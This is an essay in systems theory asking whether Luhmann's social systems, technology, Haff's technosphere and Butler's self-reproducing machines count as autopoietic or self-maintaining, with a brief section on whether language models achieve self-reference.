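A society made of people could not produce its own components, because people come from other people's bodies. Whitaker (1995), in *The Observer*, reports a defence of Luhmann by Bednarz, who thinks this difficulty comes from confusing the biological domain, where human reproduction belongs, with the social one. If autopoiesis applies to society at all, social processes have to produce social components, so Luhmann needed a component that was itself social.

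Luhmann chose communication, which he analysed as a combination of three selections. Suppose a resident rings the waterworks to say that a pipe has burst. The information is that this pipe has burst, out of everything the resident could have reported. The utterance is the act of reporting it, by telephone and in an anxious voice. Understanding occurs when the clerk tells these two apart and takes the call as a report about a pipe. The clerk doesn't have to believe the report. But communication requires understanding, so a message that nobody hears doesn't count. In the essay excerpted in *Extracts from Luhmann*, he argues that all three selections arise within communication rather than coming ready-made from outside.

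A communication is an event that ends almost as soon as it happens, so a social system lasts only if more communications follow. For example, a clerk asks for an address, a resident gives it, and the clerk reports the job to the repair crew. Each step builds on an earlier one and gives later ones something to build on. Luhmann called this operational closure, meaning that a system's operations connect only to its own earlier and later operations. Organizational closure is a different relation because it holds between constraints, which need upkeep and, unlike communications, can be repaired.

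The resident's anxiety never enters the sequence, because the clerk has only the resident's words and tone to go on. Luhmann therefore placed minds and bodies in society's environment, along with the burst pipe, though he thought society still depended on minds and bodies. As Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher explain in *From intelligence to autopoiesis* (2025), Luhmann held that communication would be impossible without minds, even though minds can only think, not communicate.

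Structural coupling is Maturana's idea of how a system is linked to its environment. Mingers (1991) explains in *The Cognitive Theories of Maturana and Varela* that an outside event can trigger a change in an organism, but the organism's own structure determines what the change will be and which events can trigger one. Light, for example, affects only nervous systems with light-sensitive cells. Two systems that keep triggering changes in each other can become well fitted to each other without either controlling the other. In Luhmann's theory, language couples minds to society in this way, and an event such as a burst pipe affects society only when somebody communicates about it.

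Luhmann also argued that modern society has divided into systems that each sort events by a two-valued code. Law distinguishes lawful from unlawful, and science true from false. *Luhmann’s Autopoietic Social System*, a critical account of the theory, gives the economy's code as payment or non-payment.

### One payment through the economy

Suppose a driver pays a garage 200 euros by bank transfer for replacing a fuel pump. The information is the sum and the bill it settles, and the utterance is the transfer. Understanding occurs when the garage treats the money as settling that bill rather than as a gift or a mistake.

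The driver could pay because an employer had paid wages earlier in the month. The garage can now pay its supplier, which pays its staff, who pay their rent. The garage accepts the money only because it expects others to accept it later, so the transfer wouldn't be a payment without other payments before and after it. The driver now has 200 euros less and decides against new tyres. That decision also belongs to the economy, because not paying is the other half of the code.

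The same payment can belong to several systems. If the new pump fails within a week and the driver sues, a court asks whether the garage broke its contract, and the payment becomes evidence in a series of legal communications. Grundmann (1993), in *Kommunikation und technische Infrastruktur*, cites Luhmann's view that such an event has a different history in each system, and that only an observer can join these into a single history.

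Fitting the pump gets the car running again, but it is not a communication, so neither the pump nor the mechanic is part of the series of payments. Luhmann thus separated the process by which payments lead to more payments from the process by which people repair machines. The model of the self-maintaining town combines the two. Luhmann argued that the first process is closed, but he did not argue this for the second.

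### Whether one communication produces another

Varela had rejected the extension of autopoiesis to institutions before Luhmann made it famous. His targets included the management theorist Stafford Beer, who had called institutions autopoietic. Varela objected partly that social relations are not productions. A cell's reactions produce molecules, whereas people in a firm give instructions and reach agreements. *Autopoietic Theory and Social Systems*, an overview on the Chinese website 公法评论, quotes his view that such relations are "better captured by operations other than productions". He also objected, as Whitaker reports, that social systems have no spatial boundary like a cell membrane. Varela therefore proposed a broader class of autonomous systems, which are closed but need not make their own components, and he left open whether societies belong to it.

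A system can be closed without being autopoietic. Mingers explains that, in Maturana's theory, activity in the nervous system always results from earlier activity there and leads to more of it, yet the nervous system is not autopoietic. The body as a whole grows and feeds the nerve cells. Society could be similar, with talk leading to more talk while other processes sustain the speakers and their telephones.

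Luhmann could answer that this comparison picks the wrong components. If communications are the elements of society, they correspond to nerve impulses, not nerve cells, and earlier impulses do bring about later ones. He also called consciousness autopoietic because thoughts follow from earlier thoughts. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether an autopoietic system has to make the things that carry out its operations, as a cell makes enzymes, or only has to continue the operations.

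In *Autopoietic Organizations and Social Systems*, Mingers acknowledged the appeal of applying autopoiesis to social systems, since clubs and businesses keep their identity while their members come and go, much as a body does while its molecules change. But he doubted that social systems meet the formal definition, and considered whether a weaker notion of closure might suit them better. He argued that one communication can prompt another, but a person has to produce it. For example, a clerk's request for an address limits what would count as an answer, but doesn't make the resident give one.

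Luhmann replied by distinguishing autopoiesis from causation. Calling a system autopoietic, he said, means only that its operations continue through further operations of its own. It doesn't identify what causes the next one. To learn why a particular operation occurs, an observer has to look at the system's structures and its relations with its environment, which includes people.

The reply is consistent, but it makes the theory less useful to anyone who wants to show that society maintains itself. The organizational account bases functions on causal contributions, such as the heart's to the body. If communications can "produce" communications in a sense that doesn't specify what causes them, their closure doesn't give anything an intrinsic function.

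Maturana objected mainly to the removal of people from social systems. Whitaker quotes his claim that the individual is "the center and motor of social phenomena". In their later work, Maturana and Varela contrasted organisms, whose components have very little autonomy, with human societies, whose members have a great deal. *Systems, Sociology and Constructivism in the Controversy Between Maturana and Luhmann* traces the disagreement to whether a social system can itself be an observer. Luhmann thought it could, but Maturana held that observers are living beings who use language.

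Maturana also reserved the word "social" for relations of mutual care, cooperation and honesty. He wrote in 1980 that a worker under capitalism is not a member of the productive society that provides a living. Cadenas and Arnold, who defend Luhmann in *The autopoiesis of social systems and its criticisms* (2015), replied that this excludes much of what social scientists study. A mining company that exploits its workers would fall outside the theory of society. But Maturana's point about individuals doesn't depend on this definition, since one could count the company as social and still hold that nothing happens in it unless people act.

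### The six-point test

Hugo Urrestarazu, a writer on autopoiesis, proposed checking such claims with a test that Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published in 1974. An observer asks six questions in order:

1. Does the candidate have an identifiable boundary?
2. Does it have components that the observer can describe?
3. Do the properties of the components account for how they interact and change?
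4. Do the components at the boundary form it through their own interactions, so that the observer isn't simply drawing it?
5. Do interactions within the system produce the components of the boundary?
6. Do they also produce all the other components, except for any that are permanently necessary for producing the rest?

A system must pass every question to count as autopoietic. A cell passes because it makes both its membrane and the molecules inside. If a firm's components are its employees, it fails by the sixth question, because it recruits people and doesn't make them.

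An economy whose components are payments does better on production, if one payment leading to another counts as producing it. But it has trouble with the fourth question, because no payments form a boundary that keeps other events out. A transfer counts as a payment because of how people treat it, and that is hard to describe as payments interacting with their neighbours.

Urrestarazu concluded that people who call societies autopoietic had not justified doing so. An organization can look autonomous and self-organizing without passing the test for autopoiesis. *Autopoiesis and Autonomy in the Space of Meaning* (2014), a reply to Urrestarazu, objects that social systems operate in a space of meaning, so rules for identifying autopoiesis in physical space are misleading when applied to them.

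This reply has some merit, because the rules of 1974 refer to the space in which a system's components exist and don't explicitly require it to be physical. But a defender who relies on this has to explain what lies next to what in a space of meaning, and which events there count as production. According to the overview on 公法评论, Luhmann never fully defined the space in which communications exist. Without a definition, nobody can tell whether the economy passes the fourth question or whether the question no longer applies.

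*Luhmann's Autopoietic Social System* makes the more sweeping complaint that Luhmann's system is "a purely logical confection" that nobody can observe or test. This goes too far. Payments leave records and court judgments cite earlier judgments, so an economist or a lawyer can follow the connections Luhmann described. But observing that one event refers to another doesn't show that one produced the other.

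### Machines in society's environment

Luhmann called technology a "functioning simplification". An engineer isolates a few causes and effects, connects them tightly and shuts out the rest, so that turning the key reliably starts the engine. People can then rely on the result without having to understand it or agree about it. Faults are also easy to notice, because the expected effect does not follow. The definition requires a tight connection but no particular material, so a practised driver's habit of changing gear without thinking also counts as technology.

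Luhmann regarded technical systems as allopoietic, since they depend on outside control and stop when the impulses that drive them stop. He placed them in society's environment, along with minds, bodies and rivers. He took society's dependence on them seriously, writing that if energy supplies failed, most people would die and conversation would end with them. But by his reasoning, this dependence does not make technical systems part of society, just as a conversation depends on the speakers' lungs without including them.

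Someone who argues that fuel pumps have intrinsic functions can't simply cite Luhmann as proof that society is closed, because his closed system contains no pumps. To include them, one would have to change what the system consists of and then show that the system with these new components is also closed.

Grundmann compares Luhmann's theory with research on large technical systems, such as railways, and thinks both have blind spots. Luhmann wanted to keep artifacts out of sociology, yet he took them for granted in explaining how modern society works. He held that a mind can be active without communication, but that communication can't come about without minds. Grundmann extends this comparison to include artifacts, which need both minds and communication to come about but can then persist without either.

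Artifacts also accumulate instead of fading as spoken words do. Grundmann estimates that time scales run from milliseconds for perceptions to about a century for large technical systems, a range of twelve orders of magnitude. He doubts that structural coupling can describe how such long-lasting things bind social systems together. Luhmann insisted that coupled systems never share elements or stick together permanently, but Grundmann replies that in large technical networks they do seem to stick together. Ministries, companies and inspection bodies must keep dealing with one another because they all deal with the same roads.

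Grundmann is right about the roads, but his claim that artifacts can persist without people holds only for a while. An unattended pumping station can flood in a storm, though a stone bridge may stand for centuries after its builders have gone. A technical network lasts the century he gives it because people replace its parts. Luhmann's theory includes this work only when somebody talks about it, orders it or pays for it.

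### Technology as a closed system of its own

Some of Luhmann's followers deal with the gap by treating technology as another autopoietic system. In *Technology as system* (2011), Reichel describes technology as a self-making system distinct from society and individual people. Its operations follow the code work/fail in a medium he calls "operativeness", and it evolves together with the people and social systems around it. Watson develops the proposal in *Observing the Environment of Technology* (2025), with examples such as the printing press and generative AI. In Watson's version, technology is operationally closed but generates and sustains its structures through feedback with human agency and social needs.

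In *Niklas Luhmann and Jacques Ellul on the autonomy of technology* (*Kybernetes*, 2023), Lovasz combines Luhmann's theory with that of Ellul, a French sociologist and theologian who regarded technology as autonomous, and even as sovereign over other parts of society. Lovasz uses this to argue that technology is a self-referential system that can't be reduced to the functions people give it.

The best evidence for the proposal is that technical problems often lead to more technology. Lovasz finds this pattern in Luhmann's 1991 book on risk. When a complex plant behaves in ways its designers didn't expect, they add control devices, which make the whole plant more complex. Old designs also restrict new ones. According to Lovasz, people still type on a keyboard layout that designers chose in the nineteenth century to keep mechanical typewriters from jamming. Reichel concludes that engineers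 can only "irritate technology", meaning that they can disturb it but its own operations determine how it responds.

The town's waterworks offers a test of this. Suppose the main pump stops at night, a sensor registers the drop in pressure, and a relay starts a spare pump. One machine's failure has started another with nobody there. But when the spare wears out, its failure doesn't make a third pump. Somebody has to notice, order a replacement, pay for it and fit it. The series of technical operations stops, and resumes only after thoughts, communications and manual work.

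Reichel could fairly reply that payments need people too, so if needing people disqualified technology, it would also disqualify Luhmann's economy. But a transfer of money is a payment only because of its relation to other payments, whereas a pump moves water whatever other machines have done before. Moving water counts as working only because the pump is for moving water. If the pump only warmed the cellar, the waterworks would call that a failure, although someone who wanted a heater might be satisfied. So the users' purposes help determine which side of the code an operation falls on.

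Some technical standards do come from other machines. The relay works if it starts the spare pump, and the pump's plug works if it fits the socket. But the relay matters because the pump does, and the pump matters because people want water. A standard could stay within the system if every machine's work helped keep other machines going in a circle. Any such circle now passes through the people who make the repairs, whom Reichel places in the environment. To complete the circle, he would have to include them in the system, and technology would then no longer be a system distinct from people.

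Computing is the most favourable case for Reichel. Zönnchen and colleagues observe that programmers use software to translate their code into instructions a computer can execute, so programs help to construct other programs. If one treats people as part of the system's environment, computing looks like a system that reproduces itself. Zönnchen and colleagues add that, from another point of view, human developers write the software, though they set aside programs written by language models. Models now write a great deal of code, which weakens the point about developers, but the loop still includes only software, not the computers it runs on.

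Zönnchen and colleagues judge that Reichel, Lovasz and an earlier paper by Watson and Romic use autopoiesis more as a metaphor than as a formal concept. Their main reason is that none of these accounts demonstrates re-entry, in which a system applies to itself the distinction it operates with. Scientists do this when they ask whether their methods for telling true from false are themselves sound.

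This is a strange reason to deny that something produces itself. In the paper's own example, the immune system distinguishes the body's cells from invaders without observing itself doing so. A bacterium reflects on its own distinctions even less, yet it is a standard case of autopoiesis. In Luhmann's theory, systems that process meaning, such as minds and societies, require re-entry, so its absence would show that technology isn't such a system. The worn-out spare pump is better evidence that technology doesn't make its own components.

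### Language models in Luhmann's terms

Language models are a harder case than pumps, because they work with language, which couples minds to society. Luhmann didn't live to see them. Hippe (2024) notes in *Transklassische maschinelle Systeme* that Luhmann deliberately left open how computers might become coupled to communication and consciousness.

Zönnchen and colleagues think this coupling now takes two forms. A programming language ties a machine strictly to its developers, since the program specifies what the machine will do. Training ties a language model more loosely to society, through patterns in what people have written. Those people could have written something else, and the model's operations could then have been different, so society has partly selected those operations in advance.

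The authors follow the sociologist Elena Esposito in calling a person's exchange of messages with a model "artificial communication". The person finds the replies unpredictable and interprets them much as they would another speaker's. According to the authors, the model computes plausible continuations without making sense of them itself. It can write a question about whether its last step was correct and then revise the step, which they count as a rudimentary form of self-reference. But they say this depends on the model's text returning to it as input.

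Re-entry would require the model to distinguish its own operations from what lies outside them, and to use that distinction to change how it operates. The authors see no reason to think current models do this and are highly sceptical that any model ever will, though they don't rule it out. They conclude that language models fall between mere tools and autopoietic systems that make sense of things, and that the models help people and societies produce meaning.

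They argue partly that these models generate text one word or piece of a word at a time, which they say doesn't naturally allow a system to refer back to itself in the right way. This argument is weak in Luhmann's own terms, because a conversation is also a sequence of short events, each of which takes up earlier ones, and he thought such sequences could describe and revise themselves. If he was right, generating text one piece at a time doesn't by itself rule out self-reference.

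The paper also judges models by two incompatible standards. It calls a running neural network allopoietic because others construct it, it relies on outside inputs and it can't reproduce its own components. But thinking doesn't produce brain cells either, and Luhmann still counted minds as autopoietic because he took thoughts to be their components. If a model did achieve re-entry, Luhmann's followers would have no reason to exclude it just because it can't make computer chips. Varela's definition would still exclude it, because people and other machines would be making the chips.

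## The technosphere as an Earth system with needs of its own

Peter Haff, a geologist and engineer at Duke University who died in 2024, put people and machines into one system, which he called the technosphere. This differs from the approaches of Luhmann, who left machines out of society, and Reichel, who left people out of technology. In his handbook entry *Technosphere* (Haff 2023), Haff included in the system most of the world's people, domestic animals and crops, farm soil, transistors, legal treatises, artworks, corporations, armies and nation states.

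The technosphere contains every factory and all the factories' suppliers, whereas the model town got its turbine blades from elsewhere. If people and machines form a closed system anywhere, they should therefore do so in the technosphere.

### People, cattle and crops as parts

Haff wanted to describe technology as a geologist describes the oceans, from outside and on a large scale. Renn, in *Metamorphosis of the technosphere*, compares this method to describing traffic by the density of cars without following any particular car. At that scale, people look more like components of the technosphere than its owners.

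Ribeiro Mendes (2021), in *Does the Sustainability of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk*, reports Haff's estimate that without the technosphere the human population would fall to about ten million, close to its Stone Age level. This dependence alone doesn't make people parts of the technosphere. A desert town depends on a river, for example, but the river would flow without the town. To be parts of the technosphere, people must also help keep it going, which they do. One speaker in Technosphere Magazine's *Taking on the Technosphere*, a debate about Haff's work, points out that people are born into a world of infrastructure and support it by paying electricity bills, topping up engine oil and clearing storm drains. Millions of people maintain it full-time.

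Haff also counted livestock and crops as parts of the technosphere. He described organisms born into it as "newly constructed technological parts" that use old design information, their DNA, captured from the biosphere. A dairy cow fits this description fairly well, since a farmer breeds and feeds it and its milk pays for the farm. But the cow's heart still keeps the cow itself alive, and a maize plant's leaves still capture light for the plant's own growth. Haff's theory can allow for this because he thought one thing could belong to two systems, as when a student belongs to both a university and a bowling league, his own example. Renn likewise treats people and their domesticated plants and animals as components of both the biosphere and the technosphere.

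To show how large the technosphere had become, Haff compared its energy use in 2013, about 17 terawatts, with the roughly 90 terawatts that photosynthesis captures. Human energy use has since risen to 19 or 20 terawatts, depending on how analysts count nuclear and renewable electricity, or a little over a fifth of what photosynthesis captures. That is large enough to matter geologically, but the size of an energy flow isn't evidence of self-maintenance, since condensing water vapour in an average hurricane releases heat at roughly 600 terawatts.

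### Six rules, then three

Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, proposed six rules for how the technosphere works:

1. Inaccessibility: large components of the technosphere can't directly influence their human parts.
2. Impotence: most people can't significantly influence large technological systems.
3. Control: a person can't control a technological system that has more behaviours than the person does.
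4. Reciprocity: a person can interact directly only with systems of their own size.
5. Performance: most people must do at least some work that supports the technosphere's metabolism, meaning its intake and use of energy and materials.
6. Provision: the technosphere must give most people surroundings in which they can survive and function.

The rules of inaccessibility, impotence, control and reciprocity are about scale. A driver can steer a car but can't reach into a microchip or take hold of the world's transport network. The word "most" allows for exceptions, such as saboteurs who black out part of a country.

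Performance and provision are closer to self-maintenance. People and the technosphere help keep each other going, much as the first two conditions of the organizational account require. For example, an electrician repairs the power grid and eats food that refrigerated lorries bring to the shops. The technosphere's parts also do very different jobs, as the third condition requires.

Haff later based these two rules on a more general one, the rule of agency. As Haff stated it in 2023, every system has the intrinsic purpose of ensuring its own survival. Under the rule of performance, a system's parts act to support that purpose, and under the rule of provision, the system acts to ensure that they do. The technosphere does this by enabling, compelling, constraining or rewarding people. Haff added that having a purpose in this sense "does not imply consciousness or intentionality".

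*3.4 The Rule of Performance* (Haff 2018), a post on Haff's blog, illustrates the idea with a student in a geology class. The student affects a professor, who affects a department, and so on up to global networks of trade and information. Some effects eventually come back to the student, perhaps as a scholarship or a change in another country's visa rules. Haff compares the student to a red blood cell, which supports the body by carrying oxygen to a kidney.

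The later rules are much harder to defend than the 2014 rules because they cover all the parts of every system, rather than most people and one particular system.

### Why lack of control doesn't show self-maintenance

Haff moved easily between saying that nobody controls the technosphere, that it maintains itself and that it has a purpose. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

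His argument about control draws on cybernetics, where Ashby showed that a regulator can narrow the range of outcomes only as far as its own range of responses allows. If a regulator has 10 responses and faces 1,000 possible disturbances, and different disturbances lead to different outcomes under any one response, it can't reduce the number of outcomes below 100 (1,000 divided by 10). One person has far fewer responses than the world's machinery has behaviours, so no individual can dictate everything it does.

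But people rarely need that much control. A thermostat with two settings can hold a room near 20 degrees even though the air can move in countless ways, because most of those movements hardly affect the temperature. A group of people also has many more possible responses than any of its members. So Ashby's result rules out complete control by an individual, but not a government cutting one kind of pollution.

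The technosphere might not maintain itself even if nobody could control it. Nobody controls a landslide, for example, and it soon comes to rest. A system can also maintain itself while someone controls it. A technician can control when bacteria in a laboratory grow by changing their food and temperature, but the bacteria still make their own enzymes.

Repairs are better evidence that the technosphere maintains itself. The defender of Haff in Technosphere Magazine observes that when part of a power grid fails, people and automatic equipment quickly get it working again. If the people belong to the system, then the system has repaired itself. Renn, who rejects much of Haff's theory, agrees that the technosphere renews its human and technological components under the control of social and technological structures that tend to outlast them. He adds that these structures can change or collapse,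 so the technosphere may not last. That is true, but a system can maintain itself without being guaranteed to last, as organisms do.

### Clocks, dunes and storms

The claim about purpose has weaker support because Haff's definition of a system is so broad. *3.1 What I mean by a system* (Haff 2018) defines a system as a recognizable set of parts that dissipates energy through organized, collective behaviour and persists through many of its own internal cycles. Haff's examples include leaves, rivers, power grids and clocks. The rule of agency therefore implies that a clock has the intrinsic purpose of surviving, even though running gradually wears it out. Similarly, a car's fuel pump would serve the car's survival even if nobody ever repaired the car.

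A sand dune also seems to qualify. Wind drives grains up the gentle side of a crescent-shaped dune and drops them over the steep side, so the dune moves across the desert while roughly keeping its shape. The grains dissipate energy together and maintain the pattern for years. On the organizational account, however, the dune has no purpose and its grains have no functions. The dune's shape steers the wind that maintains it, but the dune, like a candle flame, exerts only one constraint and so lacks closure.

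Storms also do things that shorten their own lives. A hurricane's winds increase the evaporation that feeds it, but they also stir up cold water from below, which reduces its heat supply. In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, Deacon and García-Valdecasas argue that self-organizing processes tend to undermine themselves in this way. They show how such processes can be linked so that each produces conditions that support and limit the other, which restrains this tendency. If power stations, factories and repair crews are linked like this, the technosphere may differ from a storm because of those links rather than because of the energy it uses.

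Haff defended the rule of agency in replies to readers of *4.1 What is a part?* (Haff 2018). He wrote that the technosphere, like any system, is "acting as if it were trying to survive", since otherwise it wouldn't be here to discuss. This explains why the systems people come across have lasted, but it doesn't show that they lasted because their parts worked to preserve them. A glacier may have lasted for thousands of years mainly because its valley stayed cold.

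The later rule of performance is also nearly true by definition. If a part is defined as something that contributes to a system's collective behaviour, there can be no part that doesn't contribute. Haff conceded that this looks circular and put off the problem. The definition also makes malfunction hard to describe. Haff wondered whether a flat spare tyre is still part of a car, and whether a broken-down car at the roadside is still part of the technosphere, but he settled neither question. Yet in 2014 he had called people whom illness or homelessness prevents from supporting the technosphere "broken parts", which implies that a part can fail and still be a part. The remark is chilling, but it describes only what these people do for the technosphere, not their wellbeing.

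Haff's case would be stronger without the rule of agency, under which a dune counts as having a purpose merely because it persists. The rules of performance and provision would then be factual claims about the technosphere, which someone could check by tracing who repairs what and who feeds whom.

The same caution applies to the technosphere's "needs", since a need in this sense is only a condition for carrying on. Haff thought that policies were likely to fail if they ignored technology's needs, above all its need to keep using energy at a high rate. Technosphere Magazine's *How the Technosphere Can Make the Earth More Active* describes energy as a basic need of people, the biosphere and every other process in the Earth system.

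### Waste, and when a technosphere is mature

Haff's own reservation was that the technosphere recycles very little. He argued that in a closed environment such as the Earth, any system that consumes resources must eventually recycle its waste or rely on other systems to do so, because the waste will otherwise build up and impair it. He thought the technosphere might recycle so little because it is so new, and that given enough time its materials might flow in closed loops.

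For now, the technosphere relies on older systems. *The Symbiotic Technobiosphere*, a post on an Oregon State University blog, lists oxygen, fresh water and the decomposition of organic matter among the things the biosphere supplies. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) argues that a new layer of the Earth lasts only if it can coexist with the older ones, and that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels is undermining the conditions that humans, who build the technosphere, need to exist.

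Haff described an electricity grid that "bristles with protective capabilities", as if it were an animal. In *Humanizing the Technosphere* (2019), a talk on the website Gaian Systems, Bruce Clarke objects that Haff gave "no account whatsoever" of the grid's operational closure. The objection is fair. Haff told a reader of his blog that a system pursues survival whether or not it is autopoietic, so he had little theoretical reason to look for closure.

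In *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022) ask whether the technosphere is autopoietic. They distinguish four kinds of planet. Life on a planet with an immature biosphere has little influence on the air, water and rock, whereas a mature biosphere helps regulate them. An immature technosphere, like the Earth's today, changes the planet regardless of what its civilization needs. On a planet with a mature technosphere, the inhabitants deliberately adjust these effects to sustain both civilization and the biosphere.

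Frank and colleagues write that the present phase "appears to lack" autopoietic self-maintenance. They say that self-maintenance requires operational closure, meaning that a system creates the processes and products it needs to keep those same processes and products going. This is much closer to Maturana and Varela's self-production than to Luhmann's operational closure. In their view, human activity does not meet this requirement because it is damaging the conditions it depends on. They make a weaker claim in a diagram caption, where they write that an immature technosphere has "reduced" autopoietic sustainability compared with a mature biosphere.

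Their subject also changes when they turn to the future. A mature technosphere would achieve operational closure by keeping its activities within the limits of the other planetary systems, but they call the planet autopoietic, not the technosphere. They stress that the technosphere would not function independently and would belong to a "newly enlarged whole". So they don't predict that people and machines will become a self-producing system on their own.

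To put a number on the instability, Frank and colleagues use a ratio from a climate model by Savitch and others:

γ = (S × P × N) / (B × ΔT)

Here S is the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, P is the amount each person produces, N is the largest population the planet can support, B is the birth rate without technology, and ΔT is the temperature change the civilization can tolerate. If γ is greater than 1, the civilization pushes the climate past that limit within a few generations, and its population falls. In one run, starting from conditions like the Earth's in 1850, serious climate effects begin around the year 2800 and the population halves within three centuries. The model is not a forecast, since the real climate is already warming fast.

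γ also doesn't measure closure, because it doesn't include whether factories, crews and power stations maintain one another. Yeast in grape juice produces alcohol that stops its growth and eventually kills it, but until then each cell makes its own enzymes and membrane, and these have functions. In the same way, a technosphere could be closed now and still be heading for collapse. The time scale matters. Over fifty years, the world's factories and workers replace nearly all its cars and computers and many of its power stations. If that counts as self-maintenance, a climate disaster two centuries later would end it but wouldn't show that it had never existed.

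The boundary is a bigger obstacle, at least for autopoiesis, which requires a system to produce its own. Frank and colleagues speculate that the ozone layer might be a simple membrane of the biosphere. They regard the ban on ozone-destroying CFCs and the search for dangerous asteroids as early human attempts to look after such a boundary. But the oxygen that forms ozone comes from plants and microbes, and the ban only stopped people from destroying the layer. On this evidence, the technosphere helps protect a boundary but does not produce one.

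### The dispute over human agency

Donges, Lucht and colleagues (2017), in *The technosphere in Earth system analysis*, object that Haff took an extreme position on how little people can do. They agree that technology restricts people's choices. For example, the owners of coal plants want to recover their investment, and much of society wants to keep using the electricity, so it is hard to move rapidly to renewable energy. But they see no reason in principle why societies can't abandon a large technology, and they cite the global ban on CFCs and Germany's decision to give up nuclear power.

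Donges and colleagues think Haff went wrong by comparing individuals with global technology and ignoring everything in between. For example, voters who can't individually redesign an electricity grid can together replace a government, and a government can close power stations. Donges and colleagues call this collective capacity "macro-agency". It comes from many individuals acting through networks and has no separate will. They also object that Haff's theory leaves no role for people's ability to think about their relationship to the world and change what they do as a result.

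They proposed replacing Haff's picture with computer models in which people, institutions, machines and ecosystems form a network whose members and connections change together. Human decisions would enter as rules at several levels, and the results would show how much those decisions changed the whole network. They hadn't yet built such a model.

Part of their case is weak. They argue that Haff's view is incompatible with humanistic ideas of sustainable development because, if he were right, efforts such as the United Nations' development goals would be futile. That would be unwelcome, but it wouldn't show that he was wrong. Haff replied roughly this way in 2023, saying that a detached view of physical necessity identifies which humanitarian goals people can achieve, and so defines the possible scope of humanitarian principles.

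The reply doesn't address the counterexamples. A defender of Haff could point out that manufacturers kept making refrigerators after the CFC ban, using other chemicals, and that Germany found other sources of electricity. In both cases people replaced parts of the technosphere without shrinking it, and world energy use kept rising. So the examples show that collective action can change what the technosphere is made of, but not that it can shrink it.

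Haff himself seems to have relied on collective action. He thought that well-being requires ever more energy, but that growing energy use produces harmful side effects. If these spread faster than people could respond, people would be unable to do their part and the technosphere would lose its coherence. As a short-term compromise, he suggested that people support higher energy use in return for the technosphere's "acquiescence" in directing the energy to areas such as medicine and capturing carbon from the air. No one can negotiate with the technosphere, so in practice governments and companies would have to redirect the energy, and Donges and colleagues say he overlooked their capacity to do this.

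Renn warns against this way of talking. He calls it "subject swapping", which means treating some larger power, such as Fate or Nature, as the one that acts. The anthropologist Alf Hornborg makes a related objection to crediting artifacts with agency. Renn prefers the name "ergosphere", from the Greek for work, because it emphasizes that human labour made the technosphere and can reshape it.

The technosphere could be closed even if people controlled it, as long as they are among its parts. A government that shuts a power station would then be one part of the system changing another. Haff took the lack of deliberate control as a sign that the technosphere was autonomous, whereas Frank and colleagues expect a technosphere to achieve closure only when its inhabitants regulate it deliberately.

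## Machines that reproduce through people

The factories in Haff's technosphere make new machines as old ones wear out. The nineteenth-century English writer Samuel Butler suggested that this kind of production might be a form of reproduction, with people helping machines reproduce as bees help flowers by pollinating them. If he was right, the people who build machines are part of the machines' reproductive system, and Nicholson was wrong to treat them as outsiders.

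Butler spent four years in New Zealand as a young man. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, he obtained Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived. In June 1863, under the name Cellarius, he wrote a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. He described machines as a new kingdom of life, in which usefulness to people plays the role that natural selection plays among plants and animals. He accepted that machines were still "entirely dependent upon man" for the continuation of their species. Machinery already helped to produce other machinery, but he thought machines were a long way from reproducing by themselves.

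### The clover and the bee

Butler's *Erewhon*, a satirical novel of 1872, describes a country whose people destroyed most of their machines after reading a treatise about them. The treatise's author replies to people who think that machines can never come to life because they have no reproductive system. The reply runs roughly as follows:

1. If machines systematically produce other machines, then machines have a reproductive system.
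2. Machines do systematically produce nearly all other machines, although people have to make them do it.
3. Red clover can't reproduce unless bumblebees carry its pollen, yet nobody says that it has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system.
4. So needing help from a different kind of creature doesn't show that something lacks a reproductive system.
5. Machines' need for people therefore doesn't show that they lack one, and people may be part of it.

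The author adds that human sperm are also separate little creatures that belong to our reproductive system. This example is weaker because a man's body makes sperm, whereas clover doesn't make bees and engines don't make engineers.

A critic could object that machines don't produce their own kind. A machine can make a thimble, for instance, but a thimble can't. The author answers that a butterfly doesn't directly produce a butterfly either, since it lays an egg that becomes a caterpillar and then a chrysalis. But the egg does eventually lead to another butterfly, whereas a thimble never leads to another thimble. The author's better answer compares a steam engine to a city. Each part of the engine has its own "special breeders", and other machines put the parts together. On this view, the industry reproduces as a whole.

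Only one writer in the novel seriously opposes the treatise. He regards machines as limbs kept outside the body, so that a spade lengthens the digger's forearm and a train is a foot that five hundred people can share. On this view, asking how spades reproduce is like asking how arms do. Butler didn't clearly endorse either side. He later denied that the chapters were meant to ridicule Darwin and called them an example of "the specious misuse of analogy".

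### What technology wants

In *Understanding Media* (1964), the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan also compared people to bees, calling them the sex organs of a machine world that rewards them with wealth. In *The Technium and the 7th Kingdom of Life*, the technology writer Kelly (2007) introduced the name "technium" for technology as a whole system. He told the magazine Orion that humans are "the sexual organs of technology" and necessary for its survival, but that the technium has tendencies of its own.

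Kelly thinks that technology "wants" to become more diverse, complex, specialized and efficient, by which he means that the technium tends in these directions whatever individual inventors are trying to do. His grounds are that the same trends run through the history of the universe, from galaxies to living things to tools, and are characteristic of self-sustaining systems. He builds on the view that biological evolution is inherently progressive, which he concedes is unorthodox, according to a review of his book *What Technology Wants*.

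These trends are poor evidence that technology sustains itself. Household rubbish has also become more varied and complex over the past century, but it doesn't maintain itself. Kelly's descriptions of people's place in the technium are also hard to reconcile. At the Carnegie Council's 2010 public event *What Technology Wants*, the host quoted his claim that technology "advances independently of humans". But in *Domesticated Cyborgs*, Kelly compares technology to a termite mound and calls the technium "the extended human", which is close to the view of Butler's second writer.

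### How much of the work others can do

In Butler's example, the bee only carries pollen from one flower to another, while the clover makes the pollen, the egg cell and the seed. People do far more to make a steam engine. They design it, mine and smelt the metal, operate the machines that cut the parts, and bolt the parts together.

The bee's contribution to clover is limited to reproduction. In Butler's day, red clover grew well in New Zealand but set very little seed, because the country had no bumblebees. Farmers had to import seed until settlers introduced the bees in 1885. Without bees, each clover plant still maintained its own body, as a maize plant does, whereas a steam engine rusts if nobody looks after it.

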